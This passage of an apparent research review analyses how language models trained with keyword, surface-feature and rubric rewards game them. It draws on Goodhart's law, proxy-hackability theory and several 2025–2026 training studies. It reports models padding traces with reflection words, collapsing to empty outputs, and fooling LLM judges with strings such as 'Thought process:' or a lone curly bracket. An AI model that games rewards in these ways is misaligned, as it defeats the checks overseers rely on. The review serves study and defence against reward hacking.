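If the model instead learns to insert a listed word into traces that would otherwise lack it, rechecking stays at 20%, or falls if the inserted text replaces useful work.

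A real run probably mixes the two routes. Training reinforces the word more consistently than the rechecking, because the word is the same in every rewarded trace while the text of a real recheck differs between problems. Once every trace contains the word, rechecking earns no further reward through either route.

According to Rad and colleagues, whether a model improves depends on J, the scorer's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. In the invented sample, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The rewarded quality spreads when J is positive and declines when J is negative. They confirmed the reversal at zero by using deliberately corrupted rewards to train a model to write Python programs. They conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up.

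That is too optimistic for a keyword scorer. Rad and colleagues assume that all good outputs share one error rate and all bad outputs share another, so nothing in a bad output can make a false positive more likely. But a keyword scorer rewards any output that contains a listed word, and the policy can learn to include one. Once every trace does, the true-positive and false-positive rates are both 100%, and J has fallen from 0.5 to 0. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift as the policy changes.

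### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal can break down under optimisation. The example scorer, which gives points for reflection words, mixed sentiment and analogy phrases, is vulnerable to all four.

**Regressional** error occurs because any imperfect measure contains some noise, so choosing high scores also chooses high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. The reweighted traces above show the same error: the word reached 100% while real rechecking reached only 40%. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is independent of the goal and both follow a bell curve, the goal keeps improving as the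 score rises, just more slowly. In that case, regressional error wastes effort but doesn't make the reasoning worse.

In the **extremal** case, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs may fail for extreme ones. Suppose the designer checks the example scorer on traces from an untrained model and finds that those scoring 0.4 are slightly better argued than those scoring 0. The check includes nothing like trace B, the 20-word text with no argument that scored 1.0, because an untrained model would hardly ever write it. Training raises the score, and the easiest way to get a perfect score is to write a text like B.

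**Causal.** Two things can be correlated because a third causes both. A model that notices a possible mistake may write "wait" and also fix the mistake, but writing "wait" without noticing the mistake doesn't fix it. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that teaching models to open sentences with "Wait," rather than "Next," made little difference to their accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant call setting a measure directly, without affecting its usual causes, metric manipulation.

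In the **adversarial** case, an agent with its own goals may exploit the measure. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward.

A keyword reward has the same structure as the cobra story, but a model doesn't need to exploit it deliberately. Prime Intellect's model had no information about the hidden reward and, with a billion parameters, was unlikely to be scheming. It sometimes wrote "silver" by chance, and the updates made those outputs more probable. A capable model that knows how its reasoning is scored could also aim for a high score deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones.

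### Whether any proxy is safe to maximise

A better word list would correlate more strongly with good reasoning, but a designer still needs to know how good a proxy must be before it is safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard: a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. The example scorer is hackable by this definition because it wrongly ranks a policy that always writes trace B above one that always writes trace A, the compact argument that scored 0.

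They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because no set that scores higher on this proxy is worse for the owner.

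Even this proxy can be hacked when policies choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy gives 0.6 to the first policy and 0.5 to the second, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. A language model chooses its words with probabilities, so no list of words can meet this condition.

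Useful unhackable proxies do exist when there are only finitely many policies to compare, provided that the policies don't all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a correction. Using a proxy to pick the best of three finished models might therefore be safe even when training on it is not, though the theorem doesn't identify a suitable proxy.

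The definition is also very strict, since one badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Almost every proxy in use is hackable in this sense, so a designer can't tell from the theorem whether a particular word list will do much damage.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a test closer to what designers actually do. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, and speak of hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. They prove that

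true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it gives much more weight than KL divergence does to outputs that the base policy rarely produced.

In the invented sample of 1,000 traces, the correlation between containing a listed word and rechecking a step is about 0.41. If training only reweights existing traces until all of them contain a listed word, the proxy gains 1.22 standard deviations and χ² is 1.5. The bound guarantees that rechecking rises by at least 10 percentage points, and the actual rise is 20. If training instead inserts the word into traces that the base policy would rarely have written, the proxy gain is the same but χ² is higher, and above 1.8 the bound no longer guarantees any rise in rechecking. A correlation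 measured before training therefore protects a designer only while the model writes roughly as it did then.

Laidlaw and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in five settings. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five. In a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. In the language-model setting, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose slightly with the best-tuned penalties, to 16.81 for KL divergence and 16.94 for χ².

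### How far is too far

The best-known measurements of the decline come from Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments. Then they optimised language models against these imitations and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of n outputs, the gold score R followed

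R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the penalty weight). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional error and the decline mainly to extremal error. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, and goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

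A KL penalty didn't improve the best achievable trade-off. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping the run early, although this result may have been sensitive to the settings used.

The reward for surface features can rise without quality improving first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning run in which this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

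A newer result connects the safe distance to how much the proxy's makers know about quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study reward models that learn from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They show that the greatest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gains. The tests covered picking the best of many samples and an idealised form of training, but not full reinforcement learning.

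More data helps slowly under this formula. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only 40%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the gap between a learned proxy and the true reward can grow without limit, even if the proxy fits its training comparisons perfectly.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a word list, which isn't fitted to comparisons and so has no M. By analogy, though, a fixed list holds a fixed and probably small amount of information about good reasoning. A team that trains a reward model can collect new comparisons on the outputs its policy has started to produce, which keeps the score useful further from the starting policy. With a word list, the team has to notice the new way the policy is exploiting the list and rewrite it.

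## What happened in training runs that rewarded surface features

Surface rewards have ruined some training runs and improved others, and it is hard to guess which from how crude the reward looks. One team got a large gain from a reward that counted lines, and another repaired a damaged model with a reward that counted words such as "wait" and "but". Most of these runs changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to their scores.

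### A mixture that collapsed

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* describes the failure closest to the example scorer. Kansal and Jha trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions that they generated from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between two things, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Answering a question means following a chain of these links. They taught Qwen3 8B, an open model, to imitate worked solutions to 19,660 questions, then ran GRPO on another 5,000 with various combinations of rewards. They tested the models on 3,675 new questions.

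One of the rewards was the "thinking quality" score for length, step words and numbered lists, less a penalty for repetition. Almost any trace passes the 20-character minimum that earns half the score, so in practice only the step words and numbering separate one output from another. This text would probably earn full marks on any question:

> 1. First, read the question. 2. Then compare the options. 3. Therefore one of them is right. 4. Finally, choose it.

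Kansal and Jha report that the score made outputs more readable at first but often led to reward hacking, with reasoning that achieved nothing. The "path" reward in the table below rewards the model for naming the things in the chain of facts behind the question.

| Rewards used in GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 70.86% |
| Answer: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 79.46% |
| Answer: 0.1 if right, −1 if wrong | 79.54% |
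| Path | 79.29% |
| Path, and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Path, and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
| Path, answer (1 or 0), similarity to an expert trace, thinking quality | 55.21% |

The full mixture left the model more than 15 points worse than before reinforcement learning. This drop can't be attributed to the step words alone, because no run in the paper's tables adds the thinking-quality score on its own. The mixture also contained a reward for sharing vocabulary with an expert trace, which Kansal and Jha suspect encourages mimicry. Performance also fell, to 68.03%, in a run that combined the path reward with the 1-or-0 answer reward and used neither the thinking-quality score nor the vocabulary reward.

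The small group size makes the table even harder to interpret. Kansal and Jha sampled only two outputs per question, so the higher-scoring output always has an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap between their scores. The two answer rewards are therefore equivalent when used alone, and the runs that used only one of them finished within 0.1 points of each other.

The two correctness rewards should also be nearly equivalent when combined with the path reward. A right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one under the first and 1.1 more under the second, so switching between them changes which answer gets the higher total only when the wrong answer's path reward is higher by between 1 and 1.1 points. Yet one combination scored 68.03% and the other 82.20%. Kansal and Jha attribute the difference to the heavier penalty for wrong answers. If they used the standard GRPO formula,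 that can hardly be the reason, and either chance changed the scores by many points or the runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

Combining all the rewards didn't always make performance collapse. When Kansal and Jha skipped the imitation stage and trained on 10,000 questions, the model scored 68.44% with all the rewards together and 67.56% with the answer reward alone, compared with 64.98% for the untrained model. Their report of hacking deserves some weight because they observed it directly, but the 55.21% result doesn't measure the damage done by step words.

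### Words that belong to the question

The path reward, which was part of the best result, also matches words. Its formula is

R_path = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × b, 1.5)

Coverage is the share of the path's words that appear in the trace, and b is 1 if at least two of them do. A repetition penalty then scales the result. If the path has five words, a trace with four of them scores 1.26 and a trace with one scores 0.24. The formula ignores the links between the words, so a trace in which a drug causes the disease it treats scores as high as one with the correct relationship.

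Rewarding this word match alone raised accuracy from 70.86% to 79.29%, about as much as rewarding right answers did. This probably worked because each question has its own list. To raise its score, the model has to name the relevant diseases and drugs, which the all-purpose text above doesn't do. The question may leave some of them out, and finding them is a large part of solving the problem. The list also comes from the same facts as the answer, so it works as a partial answer key.

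The training formula doesn't penalise irrelevant names, so a model could raise its coverage by mentioning every related drug it can. The list can also include terms that good reasoning doesn't need. One sample answer concerns a 17-year-old with bone cancer who may need an anabolic steroid, and the model correctly chooses the risk to a pregnancy as the main concern. The path printed with the question also includes brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The model's reasoning mentions neither and doesn't need to, but it would lose points under the formula for leaving them out.

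Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, had already found that a surface reward works better when it depends on the question. They studied general helpfulness, using rewards that anyone can calculate. The first was the number of words divided by 100. The second multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct, so 300 words with a share of one half earned the same as 150 words without repetition. The third also multiplied by the similarity in meaning between the response and the question, measured by a search model. The last used the same formula for open questions, but for questions with a fixed answer it replaced length and relevance to the question with similarity to a reference answer.

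They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as the "gold" standard. The correlation in the table shows how consistently the gold score rose with the reward over the course of training, where 1 means that they always rose together:

| Reward | Correlation with gold score | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15.9% | 126 |
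| Length | −0.66 | 16.9% | 351 |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 20.3% | 285 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 0.86 | 23.2% | 305 |
| Separate rule for fixed answers | 0.99 | 23.4% | 243 |

The win rate comes from GPT-4's comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. Under the length reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell for the rest of the run, while the length score kept rising. An earlier study had found length rewards more useful, and Kim and Seo suspect this was because its runs stopped at 400 steps.

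Multiplying the features worked better than adding them because low relevance then shrinks the whole reward. With addition, a long answer on the wrong subject still earns points for its length. Rewarding relevance alone failed in much the same way as rewarding length alone. In a second experiment, the length reward also damaged other skills, cutting the score on a large collection of language tasks from 34.9 to 7.4. The version with a separate rule for fixed answers kept the score at 34.9.

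These results are limited because the gold standard is itself a reward model, which may score long, relevant answers higher than people would. Kim and Seo also did not study reasoning, and a response can be on topic but poorly argued.

*OPERA* (2026) splits the trace into steps and rewards a step only if it contains a word from a reflection list and also makes a reference answer more probable. The size of the increase doesn't matter, which prevents the model from gaining extra reward from fluctuations in probability, and each additional rewarded step adds less than the one before. An idle "wait, let me double-check" would earn nothing unless it happened to raise the probability. A model could still gain reward by starting every useful step with "wait", whether or not it was reconsidering anything. It might also gain reward by making a mistake and then correcting it, because the correction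 would raise the probability that the mistake had lowered.

### Penalising too little reflection

The clearest success for a list of reflection words comes from *REA-RL*, which aimed to shorten a model's reasoning. The model was a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 that often kept checking long after it had found the answer. The researchers first added a common length reward to the answer check. This reward gives 1 point to the shortest output in a group, 0 to the longest, and an intermediate score to the rest, with wrong answers capped at 0.5.

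This shortened the traces by over 40%, but average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 80.39% to 76.88%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model almost stopped reflecting, going from one reflection word about every 105 tokens to one about every 814. In one printed trace, the model writes a plan in 103 tokens, checks nothing and makes an error.

To prevent this, the researchers added a reward based on the density of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but":

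R_reflect = min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1), where D = reflection words / tokens

D₀.₂ is the density of reflection words that a fifth of the training traces fall below, which was one per 225 tokens. Reflection words close together count as one. A 900-token trace gets 0 if it has four separate reflection words, −0.5 if it has two, and −1 if it has none. A trace with 40 also gets 0, so exceeding the threshold earns no extra reward.

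The researchers also changed the length reward so that wrong answers earned nothing for being short. An ablation, which is an experiment that adds or removes parts one at a time, separates the two changes:

| Rewards added to the answer check | Accuracy | Length compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 80.39% | 100% |
| None | 81.24% | 102% |
| Length | 76.88% | 57% |
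| Revised length | 77.38% | 51% |
| Length and reflection | 81.64% | 84% |
| Revised length and reflection | 82.13% | 72% |

Nearly all of the recovery came from the keyword-based reflection term, which added 4.8 points with either version of the length reward. Revising the length reward added only half a point, though it also shortened the traces. The best result was just 0.9 points above training on the answer check alone, so the reflection term mostly undid the harm from the length reward. The benefit was a model that kept its accuracy with 28% less text. Nobody tested the reflection term without a length reward, so there is no evidence that it would help a model that already reflected enough.

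Longer traces might explain the recovery just as well as more reflection does. Comparisons with other methods are weak evidence at best against the length explanation. Three other models, trained from the same starting point to reason more briefly, had lengths of 71% to 77% and accuracies of 79.1% to 80.5%, while *REA-RL* reached 82.13% at a length of 72%. However, those models also differed in other ways that could account for the gap.

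The average gap between reflection words rose from 98 tokens to 255 with the length reward and fell back to 110 with both revised rewards. These gaps are weak evidence of real reflection, because the reward counts the same words. In a separate check with a larger model, about 19% of the retrained model's text came after it had reached its answer, down from 24% for the original, so the retrained model still did some needless checking.

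The researchers also varied the threshold, using the original length reward. When they required one reflection word every 157 tokens instead of every 225, the traces grew from 84% to 97% of the original length and accuracy fell from 81.64% to 80.97%. With a looser threshold of one every 299 tokens, accuracy was 80.82%. The differences in accuracy are small, but the results suggest that requiring more reflection words mainly makes a model write more.

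### Paying for three lines of working

Ahmadi and colleagues found that rewarding the layout of the reasoning can greatly raise accuracy. They used a language model to write 50 reward functions over five rounds, giving it the earlier scores before each new round. They tested each function in a 500-step training run on a small Llama model. The best function was the line counter, which gives its full 3 points for three lines of thinking. With it, the model solved 64.9% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 43.8% with only the base rewards for answers and tags. A reward for including any arithmetic in the thinking did almost as well.

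The line reward may have helped because a small model solves more of these problems when it writes out its working, which the reward makes it do. The base rewards already check answers, which may be why functions that checked them again tended to add less.

The model could also have earned its 3 points with filler, so the team audited its test answers. They averaged 6.13 lines, with 6.47 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Calculations appeared in 63% of the lines in right answers and 51% of the lines in wrong ones. The team argues that padding would have erased or reversed these differences.

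The fact that right answers are longer than wrong ones doesn't rule out padding, because this would still be true if training had added two filler lines to every answer. The audit also checks for padding with empty lines, but the reward function ignores empty lines, so adding them would not have raised the model's reward. A better comparison would be with the number of lines before training, or after training on the base rewards alone, but the paper gives neither. The best evidence against padding is that the average number of lines is twice the number that earns reward. Ahmadi and colleagues say only that the audit rules out the most obvious hack.

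It is also unclear how much of the 21-point gain comes from better arithmetic, because the test counted an answer only if it was between the right tags. When the team also accepted answers outside the tags, the line-counting model's score rose by two points, while the score of a model trained with three of the discovered rewards rose by nine. The team doesn't report this figure for the model trained on the base rewards alone. If that model's score would also have risen by nine points, the line reward's advantage would shrink to about 14.

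The team chose the best of 50 rewards using the same test questions on which they report its score. This favours lucky runs, though luck is unlikely to produce 21 points. The short runs are a more serious limitation. Kim and Seo's length reward also looked helpful at first but later led to a decline, and a run of 500 steps may end before a similar decline begins.

### When the answer check isn't enough

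All 50 runs included the base rewards for right answers as well as any rewards for surface features, but this safeguard failed in three of them. One of the three used a bonus for very short thinking, which left the model with almost no reasoning. When the team combined five randomly drawn functions, including this bonus, accuracy fell to 2.4%.

Another function gave 1 point if the correct answer did not appear in the thinking and −1 if it did, to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. But sound reasoning usually includes the answer, so the model learned to reason without writing the number it needed and then guess, and its accuracy was 5.5%. A third function rewarded thinking that was 100 to 400 characters long, which cut longer solutions short and left accuracy at 9.4%. Staying within that range earned 4 points, nearly as much as the 4.5-point difference between a right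 answer and a wrong one.

With an answer check, a model may also keep answering correctly but stop writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to choose the better of two research ideas, with rewards only for the right choice and the right format. Near step 24,000, its outputs suddenly grew much longer and its reward dropped sharply. Then the outputs shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, and the reward returned to about its earlier level. The model was choosing about as well as before without writing any reasoning. That may be acceptable if only the choice matters, but a designer who scores traces presumably wants the reasoning too.

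### Why similar rewards helped or harmed

Four features could explain which surface rewards helped: a cap, a penalty that applies only below a minimum, an answer check, and a list that depends on the question. The table compares six rewards from these experiments. For the reflection words, the starting figure is the model's accuracy with the length reward.

| Surface reward | Where it stops paying | Answer check? | Depends on the question? | Result |
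|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Never | No | No | Gold score rose, then fell |
| Names from the chain of facts | Once each is present | No | Yes | 70.9% to 79.3% |
| Reflection words | One per 225 tokens | Yes | No | 76.9% to 81.6% |
| Lines of thinking | Three lines | Yes | No | 43.8% to 64.9% |
| Thinking of 100 to 400 characters | At 100, with a penalty above 400 | Yes | No | 43.8% to 9.4% |
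| Correct answer absent from thinking | As soon as it is absent | Yes | Yes | 43.8% to 5.5% |

A stopping point, an answer check and a condition that depends on the question don't make a reward safe, even together. The ban on writing the answer had all three and produced the worst result in the table. The only reward without a stopping point also did harm eventually, which fits the usual advice to cap such rewards.

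A model can earn each of the three helpful rewards in full while solving the problem properly. Three lines of thinking are compatible with any solution, as is one "but" every 225 tokens, and the names from the chain of facts usually belong in a solution anyway. The two rewards at the bottom penalise length and the answer itself, which a good solution often needs. A designer could check for this problem before training by scoring a few excellent traces. If they lose points, the reward will push the model away from them. The example scorer fails this check because it gives the compact argument in trace A a score of 0.

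The keyword check isn't sufficient, because excellent and empty traces may both get full marks. Caps limit how much the model can gain from empty text. A one-sided penalty, such as the one in *REA-RL*, is a cap set at a level that most traces already reach, so it mainly affects outputs that have lost the feature. A keyword list specific to the question makes it harder for empty text to earn the reward, and an answer check still rewards correct solutions after the model has satisfied the surface reward.

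In both cases where rewarding a general marker led to gains, the model also started with too little of something. The length reward had trained one model out of reflecting, and the small Llama model may have been writing too little working. A surface reward seems most useful when a model lacks something it needs and the reward stops once it has enough. Six rewards are too few to establish this, especially as they come from different models and mostly from single runs. Three of the four features are available for ethics and policy questions, but the answer check usually isn't, and both gains came from training that included one.

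### What gaming a measure may teach

Besides getting a lower test score, a model that learns to game one measure might also learn to game others, or to behave badly in ways that have nothing to do with measures. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) includes questions that test whether a model games other measures. In one, a student says they will judge the model's advice on a research paper by the number of relevant references it includes. The bad option is to add as many references as possible, whether or not they are relevant. Researchers can ask such questions before and after training and compare how often the model picks the bad option.

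*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of examples for studying this behaviour. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* when they warn that undetected hacking may lead to broader misalignment, meaning bad conduct outside the tasks where the model learned to hack. Their own experiments give some indirect support. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated on 27% of them. They then used its internal states during reasoning to extract a direction that separated decisions to cheat from decisions not to.

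Pushing the model away from cheating along this direction also made it game fewer of 309 non-programming examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. The researchers then had the model write short stories in which a character must answer an awkward question. Pushing it towards cheating made the characters lie more often, while pushing it away from cheating had a smaller effect. Cheating on tests and lying in fiction therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms in this model.

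That does not yet show that a reward for "wait" makes a model dishonest. Meek and colleagues altered the internal states of a finished model rather than training it to hack. The student in the test question also states the measure, whereas a model trained on a keyword reward usually isn't told what the reward is. To test whether that matters, one could train one model on a hidden word count and another on a count described in its prompt, then compare their honesty on unrelated tasks.

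## Replacing word lists with checklists and model judges

A keyword scorer searches a text for strings, while a language model can read the sentences around them. Many teams therefore replace the word list with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a model judge whether the text meets each one. This removes most of the errors caused by negated, quoted or paraphrased words, but models can still hack the reward. In several training runs from 2026, models earned higher rubric scores while stronger judges rated their answers worse.

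### The rubric reward

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums of the scores on separate criteria, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Some rubrics apply the same principles to every question, while others have criteria for one question only. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that also covers faults:

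R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe good qualities. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so a text earns credit for avoiding them. The result lies between 0 and 1.

An invented rubric for the confidentiality question shows the difference from a word list:

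| Criterion | Weight | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the woman doesn't know she is in danger | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says what confidentiality is for | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Limits what the doctor may reveal | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Makes a false claim | −4 | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The example scorer ranked these traces in the opposite order. A competent judge would also count "No, her employer can't protect her" as a reconsideration, but not "no need to reconsider".

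A judge mainly repairs the first inference behind a marker count, that the word shows an act of reasoning. A criterion can also ask whether that act affected or improved the answer, but the three positive criteria above don't. They are presence criteria, which a text meets by containing something, and this text meets all of them:

> She doesn't know she is in danger. Confidentiality exists so that people will seek treatment. Nobody should reveal more than the threat.

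It gets full marks without weighing anything or reaching a verdict, much like the sentence that satisfied a list of moral considerations by naming the stakeholders and the principles. The fourth criterion is an absence criterion, which rewards a text for avoiding something. Trace B's 0.25 comes entirely from making no false claim, so a blank page would get the same score.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

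Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested rubric rewards in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but was not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

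To track reward hacking, they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

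Larger policy models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, didn't help. The rate under the weak judge in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't prove that answers are getting worse. Once a model has improved as much as it can, the judge's mistakes will account for a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. The panel's own scores are more informative. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, the model's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. By these measures, much of the training with the weak judge was wasted, but the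 model still ended up better than it began. Both measures use rubrics, so they share any fault common to rubrics.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts and the judge settled for some of them. It might ask for both a warning and a limit on what the doctor reveals, and the judge would credit the warning alone.
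- In 34.6% the judge read in something the text never stated. A text may say that confidentiality matters, and the judge supplies the reason.
- In 29.4% the judge checked too loosely. A criterion may ask how a warning would affect other patients' willingness to seek treatment, and the judge credits any mention of other patients.

Most of the loose checks, 21.1% of all cases, looked only at the broad topic. This is similar to a keyword scorer's mistake, but it involves matching topics instead of strings. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, so a better judge seems to make the same mistakes less often.

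Few teams can afford a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write what the rubric requires without being shown it. Within each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The experiment also showed that the untrained model could already do much of what the medical rubrics required. Given the rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score that the run trained with the weak judge reached without it.

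### Better rubric scores and worse answers

The strong judge reduced false credit, but the model it trained still wrote answers that other graders liked less. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical model with the original in two ways. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

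| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria, and presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts a good answer should contain.

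During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a disclaimer is about the easiest thing for a model to add. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers followed each prompt through training, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria and make more factual claims, including more false ones. Absence criteria had no such link with length.

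This evidence is correlational, since nobody trained a second model on rubrics with more absence criteria to see whether its answers stayed accurate. Each combination of subject and judge also had only one run, and the graders read answers to users rather than reasoning traces. The same incentive should apply to a rubric for reasoning, since a model can also add items to a trace, but these runs don't test that.

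The panel is an imperfect reference too. Against labels from human experts, its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this standard it was as good as the panel members. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's mistakes. In the comparison without a rubric, the prompt favoured the original model by telling the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. This could only matter if the trained model's answers contained errors.

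### Credit for an empty answer

A judge can fail on far simpler texts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, only checked whether an answer matched a reference solution. The policy collapsed to outputs of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge kept marking them correct.

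The team then tried ten empty replies on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, 3.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% for Claude 4. LLaMA3-70B accepted a single blank space 77% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt did, perhaps because a judge that sees a question next to its correct answer grades that pair and overlooks the reply.

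To fix the judge, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model solutions to their first sentences, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the empty replies, accepting at most a few percent on general questions, and agreed with human graders about as well as before.

Later judges have mostly stopped accepting that phrase. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports an audit on 471 problems in which Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, run without its thinking mode, accepted it 3.2% of the time but accepted a lone opening curly bracket 84.7% of the time. A designer who tests only the openers that fooled earlier judges would miss the bracket, but training would reinforce it even if the policy wrote it only occasionally.

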